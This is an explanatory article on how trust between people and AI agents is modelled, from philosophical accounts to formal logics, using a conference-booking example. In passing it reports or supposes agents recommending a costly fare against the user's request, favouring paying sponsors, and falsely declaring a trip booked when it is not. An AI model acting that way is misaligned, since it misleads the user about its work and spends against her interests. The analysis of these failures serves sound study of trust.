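# Trust between people and AI agents: how it is modelled, and whether it can rest on measured system properties

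## What does it mean to trust an AI agent?

A person trusts another party when they expect it to do something for them and stand to lose if it does not. Philosophers and social scientists have mainly studied trust between people, while engineers have studied trust between people and automated machinery such as driving systems. AI agents are a new case because people now give them whole tasks, along with the accounts and money they require.

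An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant similarly, as a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and executes sequences of actions on the user's behalf. Today an agent is usually built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Its tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a mailbox, an airline's booking page or a payment service. The model selects a tool, receives the result and selects again, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

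Suppose a person asks an agent to book a conference trip with a company card. The agent must get the dates right, stay within the budget and keep her passport data private. If she had only asked a chatbot which flights would suit her, a wrong answer would have done little harm, because she could have checked it against the conference programme before buying anything. But the agent makes the purchases itself, so by the time she reads its report, the airline may have charged the card and the hotel's cancellation deadline may have passed.

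More steps make this worse. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes twenty steps without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Independence is a crude assumption. An agent that checks its own work can repair some errors, but a wrong date at step two can also carry over into the hotel booking and the return flight. Many of the steps also happen out of sight. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that programming agents make intermediate decisions and that people cannot feasibly inspect everything they produce. Access to data is another problem. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a travel-reservation tool whose specification loosely asks for relevant user data, so the language model has to interpret "relevant" and may collect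 and pass on more than the booking needs.

### Trustor, trustee, task and vulnerability

The person with the card is the trustor, and the agent she trusts with a task is the trustee. The task is included because trust is rarely complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes it as generally a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The cardholder may trust the agent to find flights but not trust it with her passport number.

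The trustee can be less obvious. Gabriel and colleagues separate trust in an assistant from trust in the organisation that develops it. In one of their examples, a user believes that her assistant picks holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Since the software works as its developer intended, she has misjudged the developer.

Vulnerability is the trustor's exposure to loss if the trustee fails. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust requires the trustor to see some outcome as both undesirable and possible. They note that an experiment therefore doesn't measure trust if it merely asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. The loss need not be large. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue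 that everyday decisions with small risks also need some trust, only less of it. They therefore reject one tradition's restriction of the word to situations in which the possible loss exceeds the possible gain.

Control reduces vulnerability. If the cardholder approves every payment herself, she has less need to trust the agent with money, but no less need to trust it with the passport, which it already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past some threshold, the more a trustor monitors and constrains a trustee, the less she trusts it. Gabriel and colleagues say that evidence also lowers the need for trust as it accumulates. Anyone who tried to put trust on a firm footing by gathering complete evidence would therefore remove the need for it. In practice, nobody has complete evidence about an agent's next booking. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review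 of research on how people use automatic systems, say that trust guides people when complexity and unforeseen situations make a full understanding of the machine impractical.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor. Reliance is the act of proceeding on the assumption that something will work, whatever one believes about it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trustee that would justify trusting it with a given task. Ideally all three occur together, but each can occur without the others.

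Trust is an attitude, and a person can trust an agent without relying on it and without the agent deserving that trust. For example, a manager has watched a polished demonstration and believes that a certain agent would book any trip perfectly. His company requires him to use a human travel desk, so he never gives the agent anything to do. The agent in fact mishandles time zones and would have booked the wrong night.

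People sometimes rely on an AI system without trusting it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions to examine how students judge answers from AI systems and from human experts. Some students thought the AI was "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because when they were stuck at two in the morning it was "my only option". If they were right about the maths, the system was also not trustworthy for the task. According to the study, availability and anonymity drove the use, so a more accurate AI might not reduce overreliance.

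People can also fail to recognise that an agent is trustworthy. An agent might be able to book the conference trip correctly while the cardholder refuses to use it because last year's version booked her into two hotels at once. Gabriel and colleagues mention that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate the current one.

Many philosophers would object to the description of the manager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most regard trust as a kind of reliance with some extra factor, so a man who never relies on the agent is at most disposed to trust it. They disagree about what that factor is. The philosopher Annette Baier thought it was the possibility of betrayal. People may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. If an AI agent books the wrong week, it is unclear whether it has betrayed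 the user, and some philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Gabriel and colleagues still apply the word "trust" to AI systems, in a broader sense, because users often experience the relationship as one of trust and because trust in a system can derive from trust in the people who built and tested it.

It is useful in experiments to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers treat trust as a user's overall impression of a system, and reliance as what the user does case by case, accepting one piece of advice and rejecting another. The two can differ greatly. Someone may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

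Trustworthiness also varies with the task. Aleti and colleagues list many dimensions of trustworthiness, including correctness, security, transparency and honesty about uncertainty, and hold that no single one is both necessary and sufficient. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) adds that such a list cannot by itself settle which property should take priority in a particular deployment, which depends on where the agent works and how it is set up. For the conference trip, accuracy about dates and discretion with the passport matter much more than elegant prose in the itinerary.

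Trust can also be warranted or calibrated. It is warranted when the trustee's trustworthiness causes it, a condition that Jacovi and colleagues state formally. It is calibrated when its strength matches how well the system performs. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, characterises calibration by the absence of misuse and disuse. Lee and See use these terms for relying on automation inappropriately and for rejecting capabilities it has. Trust can be calibrated by luck, as when the cardholder has great confidence in an excellent agent because she likes its logo. Her trust is not warranted, and she would trust the agent just as much after an update that ruined it.

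### What to know before handing over the card

A careful cardholder would have a number of questions, and recent tests and proposals suggest that none of them is idle.

- Can the agent do the job at all? It has to find the right dates, complete the bookings and keep count of the money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a set of spending tasks for agents, gives some comfort here: Gemini 4 Argon from Google, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, with no payment or budget errors.
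- What happens if a seller is dishonest? On 26 adversarial tasks in the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Nine requests sought a second payment for data that the agent had paid for before; Claude Opus 5.5 refused every one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every one. The maker's name on the product would have told the cardholder very little.
- Will it spend in her interest? *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that recommend purchases after reading a user's mailbox. In one example the user asks for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent finds three emails about finance, infers that she would pay more, and recommends a $601 business-class seat although a $91 ticket exists. One example gives no rate of failure, but the paper reports that such misalignment can arise even when the prompt tells the agent to act in the user's best interest.
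- Where will the passport data go? *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents in everyday services such as ordering and payment, includes a rule against putting a user's ID number in the remarks on an order. A person might not think to forbid that.
- When will it stop and ask? Another *Risky-Bench* rule forbids an agent to call a payment tool without the user's explicit final confirmation. The cardholder needs to know whether her agent observes such a rule, or whether she has to enforce it herself.
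- Will it stick to the task when something goes wrong? The fare may rise between search and purchase, or the conference hotel may fill up. She would want the agent to keep looking within the budget, and neither abandon the trip half-booked nor quietly drop the limit.
- How much can she lose, and who bears the loss? *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) works through a contract in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent for a three-night trip and a visa. It caps commitments at 2000 EUR including fees and allows disclosure of the passport only to the designated consulate. A separate 300 EUR sits in escrow, to be refunded if the consulate refuses the visa or the contract expires after 30 days. If the enforcement works, the family can know the most the trip will cost without knowing much about the agent.

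### Beliefs about an actor or measurements of a system

Researchers disagree about what kind of answer should satisfy her. On one view, she is justified in trusting the agent when she has well-grounded beliefs about it as an actor. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that risk concerns an outcome, whereas trust is about somebody and consists mainly of beliefs about the other's qualities, such as ability, willingness and persistence; a probability of success alone leaves out what she would need to know to choose a remedy. The rival view asks for measurements of the agent as a system. Aleti and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a system property, and *Agent Money Benchmark* recommends granting spending authority according to each model's measured performance, with receipt and price checks before payment. Both views have problems. An agent may have nothing that can properly be called willingness,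 in which case a belief in its willingness is false. A test of whether agents can find and book flights, meanwhile, could have missed the $601 recommendation, which was not a failure to complete a search. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that observed behaviour does not capture everything that makes such agents trustworthy, and that how they reach their decisions also matters. The two views can be compatible, since a measurement can serve as evidence for a belief. It remains open whether any measurement can support the belief that the agent will do the task as the cardholder needs it done, or whether good enough measurements would make that belief unnecessary.

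## What beliefs make up trust in the socio-cognitive model?

The socio-cognitive model, which explains how people act together in terms of their beliefs and goals, is the most detailed account of trust as a set of beliefs about an actor. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) first set it out in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification*, for multi-agent systems (MAS), in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment. Their 2000 paper lists the beliefs and gives a formula for their combined strength. *Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010) extended the model to emotions, institutions and technology.

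In this model only someone with goals can trust, because a person who wants nothing has nothing to lose. The trustor wants a result and counts on the trustee's action to bring it about. In the travel example, the cardholder wants to be at the conference, with a room for the right nights and within budget, and counts on the agent to book the trip. The action can succeed without producing the result, for example if the agent books everything correctly but the airline then cancels the flight. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for trustees without minds, but their 2000 paper deals only with trustees that have beliefs and intentions, so the example treats the AI agent as if it had them.

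### The seven beliefs

The cardholder's first belief is about *competence*. She thinks the agent can produce the result she needs, which means it can find flights, read a hotel's cancellation terms and keep track of the money. Its general cleverness matters only as far as this trip requires it.

She also needs to believe that the agent will do what she needs, which is a belief about its *disposition*. An agent that finds a $91 fare and then recommends a $601 seat is competent enough, but she would be wrong to believe it is disposed to book cheaply.

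The *dependence* belief is about her own situation. She thinks either that she can't get the trip booked without the agent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call strong dependence, or that she is better off using it, which they call weak dependence. She could book the trip herself in an evening, so her dependence is weak. If she thought booking it herself would be quicker and safer, she might admire the agent and still have no reason to give it the card.

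*Fulfilment* is the belief that the result will come about, for example that an employee will get to a conference and have a room there. She may be quite sure of this without trusting anyone in particular, if she knows only that "somebody at the office sorts out travel".

When the trustee has a mind, disposition takes the form of *willingness*. The cardholder believes that the agent has decided to book the trip and intends to do it. An alarm clock, by contrast, is disposed to ring at seven without intending anything. To believe that a trustee is willing, the trustor needs some picture of its mind, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty when the trustee is software.

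Intentions can change, so she must also believe in the agent's *persistence*. Castelfranchi and Falcone mention two threats to it, a serious conflict among the trustee's goals and an unpredictable character. For example, if the conference hotel fills up after the agent has bought the flights and the agent also aims to finish quickly, it may declare the trip booked anyway, and she would not find out until she arrived at the hotel.

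The last belief is about the agent's *self-confidence*. The cardholder should believe that the agent knows it can do the task, because a trustee who doubts his own ability is hard to trust. An agent unsure about visa forms might hand the task back halfway or never begin it. An overconfident agent may be worse than a doubtful one, but the belief requires that the trustee *knows* he can do the task. Since nobody can know something false, an agent with unfounded confidence doesn't qualify.

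The seven beliefs overlap a good deal. Willingness and persistence specify what disposition means for a trustee with a mind, and fulfilment largely follows from the other beliefs and a judgment of the circumstances. Castelfranchi and Falcone use trust *in* somebody, in the strict sense, to mean chiefly the beliefs about competence and disposition.

Many people don't run through seven beliefs before tapping "book". The 2010 book *Trust Theory* allows for this, with sections on implicit beliefs and trust by default and a chapter on intuitive and emotional forms of trust. This makes the model more realistic but also harder to test, because it can always explain an unreflective act of reliance by a belief that the person never noticed. Elsenbroich, in a review of the book, doubts that one theory can cover every use of the word "trust". She compares the expectation that a program will do a calculation,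 which is purely about competence, with a fan's expectation that England will win the next World Cup, which may be wishful thinking. She thinks the book captures many features of trust, but that a web of separate definitions for separate fields might be more useful.

### Causes inside and outside the agent

Even an excellent agent can't book a room in a full hotel. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore distinguish two ways a trustor can explain expected success or failure. Internal attribution explains it by the trustee's own qualities, such as competence, willingness and persistence. External attribution explains it by circumstances, such as whether a room is free, the airline's website works and the bank allows the payment.

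They illustrate the difference with two people who may expect a man to fail with the same probability. One trusts him completely but thinks his task is impossible, while the other thinks the task is easy but doesn't trust him enough. The two might decide differently about relying on him, and they would certainly do different things to improve the odds. If the circumstances are the problem, the trustor can remove obstacles, set rules or arrange guarantees. If the trustee is the problem, she can work on his motivation, skill or confidence, or choose somebody else. Safe circumstances also let her delegate with less trust in the trustee himself.

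The boundary between trust in the trustee and trust in the surroundings isn't sharp. A capable agent that notices rooms near the conference are selling quickly, and books the hotel before the flights, has partly created its own opportunity. Castelfranchi and Falcone count the ability to do this as part of trust in the trustee. Beliefs about the surroundings can also affect trust in the trustee, since someone who knows the surroundings are safe may start to wonder how the trustee would cope if they weren't.

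### The degree of trust

Trust comes in degrees, and Castelfranchi and Falcone object to models that attach a number to it without saying what the number measures. They compute theirs from the strength of the trustor's beliefs:

degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief that the trustee will do it

belief that the trustee will do it = belief in intention × belief in persistence

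Each term lies between 0 and 1. "Ability" is competence. "Opportunity" is the external part, meaning that circumstances will allow the action to achieve the result. The product leaves out dependence because it affects whether to delegate at all, and fulfilment because it is roughly what the product estimates. Self-confidence also has no separate term.

Suppose the cardholder is comparing two agents and holds the following beliefs about them. The numbers are invented.

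| | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Agent B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The degrees of trust are equal, but she should treat the agents differently. Agent A is skilled but tends to drop the task when something goes wrong. She could give it the flights and the hotel as two short tasks, or have it report after every booking so that she notices when it stops. If this raised her belief in its persistence to 0.95, the degree of trust would rise to 0.77. A better flight-search tool would help little, since even perfect ability would raise the degree only to 0.60. Agent B keeps going but makes mistakes, which more frequent reports wouldn't prevent. It needs better tools or an easier trip. Raising its ability to 0.95 would also raise the degree of trust to 0.77, whereas perfect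 persistence would raise it only to 0.63.

One difficulty with the numbers is that the strength of a belief, as Castelfranchi and Falcone define it, combines how probable the trustor thinks the fact is with how far she trusts the belief. A 0.70 for persistence might come from a record in which agent A finished seven of ten disrupted trips, or from a salesman's assurance, which she only half believes, that the agent always finishes. In the first case she should change how she uses the agent, and in the second she should first find out more about it. The 0.70 doesn't show which case she is in, just as the single 0.57 doesn't show the difference between the agents.

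The other difficulty is where the figures come from. The 2000 paper names many sources of belief besides personal experience, including observation, reasoning, stereotypes, reputation and what other people report, but it gives no procedure for turning them into a figure such as 0.70. The 2010 book contains a computer implementation based on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between true and false. Elsenbroich still found it unclear how to put so broad a model into practice, and criticised its lack of connection with empirical findings. The formula is therefore best read as describing how beliefs combine once someone has them.

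### When the beliefs are not independent

The terms can be multiplied only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone state as an assumption. This assumption easily fails, because an agent's persistence matters most when something has gone wrong, and the trips that go wrong are often the ones that demand the most skill.

An agent might face easy and hard trips equally often, with opportunity and intention both set to 1. On easy trips it always has the ability and always persists. On hard trips it has the ability half the time and persists half the time, and the two are independent. Averaged over all trips, ability and persistence are each 0.75, so the formula multiplies them to get 0.56. But the agent completes every easy trip and a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.625 of all trips, so the formula underestimates its success rate.

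The formula can also err in the dangerous direction, by overstating the chance of success. Suppose the cardholder doesn't know which of two versions of an agent she has, and thinks them equally likely. One is highly skilled, but a sponsor has paid its developer to favour certain hotels, so its ability is 1 and its intention to serve her is 0.5. The other is loyal but clumsy, with ability 0.5 and intention 1. Ability and intention again average 0.75 each, and their product is again 0.56. But each version succeeds only half the time, so the true chance of success is 0.50. In this case, evidence of skill ought to lower her belief in the agent's intention, and the formula can't account for that.

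Under probability theory, the product is exact if each term is conditional on the ones before it: how likely the opportunity is, how likely the agent is to be able given that opportunity, how likely it is to intend the task given both, and so on. The cardholder would then ask whether the agent persists on the kind of trip where it needs to, which is a better question than whether it persists in general, but harder to answer. The socio-cognitive account already includes the observation that able trustees create opportunities, which is hard to reconcile with independence.

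### From a degree of trust to a decision

The cardholder has to turn a degree of trust between 0 and 1 into a yes-or-no decision about handing over the card. As a first approximation, Castelfranchi and Falcone say that delegating is right when the risk accepted in case of failure is smaller than the expected gain from success. If a finished trip is worth €600 to her in saved time and a failed one costs her €300, then at a degree of trust of 0.57 the expected gain is about €341 and the expected loss about €129, so she should delegate. The full comparison also includes alternatives such as doing the task herself or using another agent.

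The model includes a separate threshold for acceptable damage. A person refuses to risk a loss above this threshold, however unlikely the loss or attractive the gain. If the cardholder couldn't bear to lose more than €5,000 and the card has a limit of €20,000, she refuses to delegate, although the calculation above favours it. A spending cap of €2,000 would bring the worst possible loss below her threshold without changing her beliefs about the agent.

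The threshold differs from person to person, which helps to explain why two people with the same opinion of an agent can make opposite choices. Taken literally, though, it would forbid nearly every delegation, because almost all carry some minute chance of ruin. For example, a stranger might steal the trustor's identity. People delegate anyway, so a usable threshold must leave out possibilities that are too remote, and this requires judging probability, which the rule was supposed to ignore.

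### Reason-based trust and faith

Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust reason-based to the extent that the trustor's beliefs rest on good evidence and sound inference, and faith to the extent that they don't. For example, two cardholders may both put an agent's persistence at 0.90, but one has watched it recover several times when a hotel was sold out, while the other just feels that it wouldn't let her down. A person with faith not only lacks evidence but feels no need to look for it. Repeated experience can justify reason-based trust even if the trustor doesn't understand how the trustee works.

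Most trust combines beliefs supported by evidence with beliefs taken for granted. The first cardholder has good evidence that her agent can deal with full hotels, but she may simply assume that it handles her passport scan safely. Both beliefs count towards her degree of trust and contribute to her decision. The degree of trust therefore can't show whether the trust is warranted, because that depends on the grounds for each belief.

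According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, a decision to trust can be irrational because the trustor's beliefs are ill-founded, or because she accepts too much risk for her degree of trust even though her beliefs are sound. For example, a cardholder may correctly put her degree of trust in an agent at 0.57 but still take too much risk by letting it book a trip she must not miss.

They also think that people can gather too much evidence. Each further check takes time or money, and the trustor should stop when the next one wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify it. An overly cautious trustor can also pass over good trustees, supervise so closely that she gets in the way, or specify the task so narrowly that the trustee can't use what he knows. For example, a cardholder who dictates the airline, the hotel and the order of booking prevents the agent from looking for a better combination.

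### Does "trust" add anything to calculated risk?

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1993) argued that most talk of trust is unnecessary. He held that people in business estimate gains and hazards, arrange safeguards, and go ahead if the balance is favourable. In his view, calling such a decision trust explains nothing further and can mislead naive people about how commerce works. He called "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms and reserved the word "trust" for special relations between family, friends and lovers.

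One of Williamson's examples is a girl who accepts a young man's company and is then at risk of assault. He says that she took the risk because she got the calculation wrong or couldn't think of a polite refusal in time, and that the concept of trust doesn't help explain the case.

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right to drop the word "trust" if it meant only a subjective probability (a person's own estimate of how likely something is), because the word would then be redundant. To show that trust involves more, they give the girl an anxious father and a brother who goes to the same school as the young man. The father would ask his son what the young man is like, how he was brought up and whether he has a conscience. He wouldn't ask for the probability of an assault or the colour of the young man's car. An account of the beliefs that make up trust can explain why some facts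 matter to the father and others don't, which a probability alone can't do.

This reply only partly succeeds. Williamson could answer that character matters to the father because it changes the probability, while the colour of the car doesn't. Probability theory has a good definition of relevance along these lines, but it can't supply the knowledge that character is the thing to ask about. That has to come from some picture of how people work, and the reply is right on this point. Williamson could accept that picture, though, and still call the result a well-informed calculation.

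A second argument, from Castelfranchi and Falcone, concerns remedies. Someone who knows only that an agent's chance of success is 0.57 can't tell whether to buy it better tools or split up its task. This is a serious objection to using one number, but it doesn't show that a theory of trust is needed, since engineers trace the possible failures of a pump to its valve, motor and power supply without one. Trust in people differs because some remedies, such as a promise, a friendship or a norm, can change what the trustee intends. Castelfranchi and Falcone complain that economists translate all of these into rewards and penalties, and so can't explain how a belief about a norm creates a goal, or why training helps. An economist can reply that a dislike of breaking promises is one of the trustee's preferences, but he would still have to find out how strong it is in this man, and would ask much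 the same questions as the father.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's remaining argument is that people might decide differently at the same overall risk, depending on whether the risk lies in the trustee or in the circumstances. They offer this as a possibility and report no experiment. A fair test would have to hold both the odds of failure and the losses equal. Agent A tends to leave a trip half-booked and agent B tends to book the wrong dates. If one of these mistakes costs more to fix, someone calculating risk carefully would already prefer one agent to the other. If people still chose differently when the odds and losses were equal, calculated risk would not describe their behaviour.

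So the authors argue convincingly that a single probability is too little to act on, but less convincingly that no calculation could contain what they call trust. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Williamson called calculative trust a contradiction in terms, whereas Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, argued that *non*-calculative trust is the contradiction. In his view, people do calculate when they trust each other for the sake of cooperation, but they have to hide the calculation, even from themselves.

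### A logical version

The model as its authors present it is mostly in ordinary language, and words such as "able" and "willing" can bear several meanings. Logicians have tried to fix them. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, a workshop paper of 2008 with Castelfranchi among its authors, reduced the model to four conditions. A revised version followed as *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010). In the workshop paper, *i* is the trustor, *j* the trustee, α an action and φ the result that *i* wants. With the names of the conditions shortened, the definition is:

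Trust(i, j, α, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ B(i, j can do α) ∧ B(i, α by j brings about φ) ∧ B(i, j intends α)

The sign ∧ means "and", and B stands for "believes". So *i* trusts *j* to do α for the sake of φ if *i* has the goal φ and believes that *j* can do α, that *j* will bring φ about by doing α, and that *j* intends to do α. Their example is a seller who sends a product. The buyer wants the product and believes that the seller can send it, that sending it will get it to her, and that the seller intends to send it.

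Herzig and colleagues define each condition in simpler terms. An agent has a goal if it prefers the futures in which the goal eventually comes true. It is capable of an action if the action is possible for it, and intends the action if it prefers to do it here and now. They call this occurrent trust, because it concerns the present occasion. They also define dispositional trust, for a trustor who wants nothing at the moment. A cardholder with no trip planned may believe that the agent would book one properly if she asked, under certain conditions. For the seller, the conditions include knowing the buyer's address, believing that the buyer has paid, and a postal service that isn't on strike. The condition for willingness is the hardest to specify, because a trustee can have many sufficient reasons to act. He may believe, for instance, that the trustor wants his help or that he is obliged to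 give it.

This more precise account differs from the original in two ways. The 2000 paper treats ability as internal to the trustee, whereas Herzig and colleagues treat capability as external and only intention as internal. Either choice is defensible for an AI agent, since what it can do depends partly on the tools connected to it. Herzig and colleagues also leave out persistence. An intention to act here and now is enough for posting a parcel, but a trip takes many steps, and the intention has to last through all of them.

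The third condition is strict because it requires the trustor to believe that the result will follow from every possible execution of the action. Under this condition, a cardholder who thinks the airline might cancel does not trust the agent to get her to the conference, although Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that trust always leaves some uncertainty. The logicians mention a more elaborate version, in which the action need only make the result more probable, but set it aside for simplicity.

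### A probabilistic version

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) reintroduces uncertainty with a logic in which beliefs have probabilities and an agent revises them after each new observation. The logic is designed to let a computer automatically check statements about trust between people and robots. It has separate operators for competence trust, disposition trust and dependence, but omits fulfilment.

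They illustrate it with a small game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn the $15 into $40, and then either shares it, so that each has $20, or keeps it all. Alice doesn't know whether Bob is at heart an investor or an opportunist, and gives each an even chance. One of their formulas, in simplified notation, is:

DT≥0.9 (Alice, Bob) ◇ (Bob keeps the money)

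DT stands for disposition trust and ◇ for "at some point in the future", so the formula means that Alice can trust Bob, with probability at least 0.9, to keep the money for himself at some point. In ordinary speech, we would say that Alice *expects* Bob to keep the money, and that she *trusts* him only if she expects something she wants. Herzig and colleagues included the trustor's goal in their definition to separate trust from mere foresight. Huang and colleagues' operator measures an expectation about Bob's will, and the user has to apply it to a result that Alice wants.

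Competence and disposition differ in which of Bob's intentions count. For a statement of the form "at least this probable", competence trust takes the best case over all the intentions the rules allow Bob, while disposition trust takes the worst case over the intentions he might actually adopt. The model then weights the result by Alice's beliefs about what has happened so far. Suppose Alice has just invested and thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor, who would certainly form the intention to share, or an opportunist, who would certainly form the intention to keep. Her competence trust that Bob will share is 1, because either type is able to share. Her disposition trust is 0.5, because only an investor would share.

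Huang and colleagues prove that the general checking problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and every formula, though they identify restricted versions that a computer can handle. They also acknowledge a problem with their definition of disposition trust, because it relies on the intentions that Bob might really adopt, which Alice generally can't observe. An alternative definition would use her own expectations about him instead. In their example, she thinks that even an investor would share only three times in four, so her disposition trust under the alternative definition would be 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, which she could calculate from her own beliefs.

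## How do other models explain or compute trust?

Under the socio-cognitive model, the cardholder needs beliefs about an agent's intentions, which she can't observe. Psychologists have described trust in terms of other qualities of the trustee, some of which are easier to find evidence for. Computer scientists have often ignored the trustee's mind and computed trust from a record of results. A more recent proposal defines trust in an AI system as the expectation that it will keep a stated contract.

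### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor expects that party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. The three had managers and employees in mind, and they limit the definition to trustees who seem to act of their own volition. By this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it. Predictability isn't enough for trust. An employee may be able to predict that his boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, and withhold bad news for that reason.

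Earlier authors had listed as many as ten qualities that make a person trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to three:

- *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. A manager may trust a good analyst with the figures but not with an important customer.
- *Benevolence* is the trustee's wish to do good to this trustor, apart from any profit. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without having to and without reward.
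- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A man who sticks firmly to the principle of profit at any cost doesn't qualify, unless the trustor shares it.

The trustor learns about these qualities at different speeds. She can judge a stranger's integrity from his past conduct, whether his actions match his words, and what credible people report about him. Benevolence towards her shows mainly in how he treats her, so Mayer and colleagues expect it to matter more as the relationship develops. Sometimes she has to make herself vulnerable before she can get any evidence of it. Until she has evidence, her trust depends on her propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs from person to person.

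Ability matches competence in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, while benevolence and integrity are better understood as reasons why a trustee might be willing. Willingness doesn't require benevolence, since a human travel agent may book carefully for the commission. Nor does benevolence guarantee willingness, since a fond uncle may wish the traveller well and never get round to booking. Integrity also supports persistence, since someone who keeps his promises is less likely to give up when a hotel is full. Propensity has no counterpart among the seven beliefs, because it belongs to the trustor and isn't a belief about the trustee.

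The trustor compares her trust with the risk she perceives, and goes ahead if the trust is greater. The perceived risk covers only what lies outside her relationship with the trustee, so her doubts about him don't count twice. The comparison is hard to apply literally because Mayer and colleagues give no common scale for trust and risk. In their model, a good result improves her opinion of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on what she thinks caused it. She learns less under strict controls. If the cardholder approves every payment, she finds out little about how the agent would spend without her.

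### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They acknowledge that automation has no intentions. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, and both depend on intentions.

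They divide the evidence about a machine into three kinds. *Performance* is what it does, including its reliability and past results. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. A machine can have a purpose without having intentions because, in their view, it embodies its designers' intentions.

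Lee and See pair performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. Performance is good evidence of competence, although an agent can also get good results because its trips were easy. Process and integrity both concern consistency, but an algorithm can suit a task without the system holding any principles. Purpose and benevolence match least well, because purpose concerns the developer's intentions rather than the agent's. An agent whose developer meant it to serve travellers might still recommend the $601 seat. Evidence of purpose therefore supports a belief about the developer's willingness, but the cardholder also needs evidence that the developer succeeded.

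The three kinds of evidence can support one another. Someone who sees a system perform well may infer something about how it works, and someone who knows how it works can estimate how well it will perform. According to Lee and See, trust based on several kinds of evidence can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. People may not use all three equally. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

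Lee and See also describe two ways trust can fail to match a system, besides being too high or too low overall. Trust has poor *resolution* if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when someone rates their trust in an excellent agent at 0.80 and in a poor one at 0.75. It has poor *specificity* if it doesn't differ between functions or change over time. A cardholder with highly specific trust might rely on an agent for flights but not for visa forms, and might reconsider after an update. A single score for "the agent" doesn't capture these distinctions.

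Trust can come from things other than evidence. Lee and See report that people took longer to respond to warnings from a system that gave false alarms, but that gossip understating the number of false alarms counteracted this effect. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, separate cognitive and social grounds for trust from affective ones, which rest on an emotional bond. They question how far affective trust applies to AI, because nobody can reasonably expect the bond to make the system behave better. The cardholder's fondness for an agent won't make it search harder for a fare, whereas a friend may keep a promise out of affection.

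Researchers have built questionnaires on both psychological models, but many studies of software development instead equate trust with how often programmers accept an assistant's suggestions. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. Acceptance rates measure reliance, and a programmer may accept a suggestion only because she is short of time.

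### Trust as a number learned from experience

In his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) wanted a definition of trust that a programmer could build into an artificial agent. The agent, as trustor, would use it to decide whether to cooperate with other agents. Marsh treats trust as a judgement informed by experience of others' behaviour. He also applies it to inanimate things, which the volition requirement of Mayer and colleagues would exclude.

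In the formalism, an agent has a basic readiness to trust, a general level of trust in each of the other agents, and a level of trust in that agent for a particular situation. It cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a threshold, which depends on the risk and on how competent it thinks the other agent is. An optimistic agent bases its estimate on the highest trust value it remembers, and a pessimistic one on the lowest.

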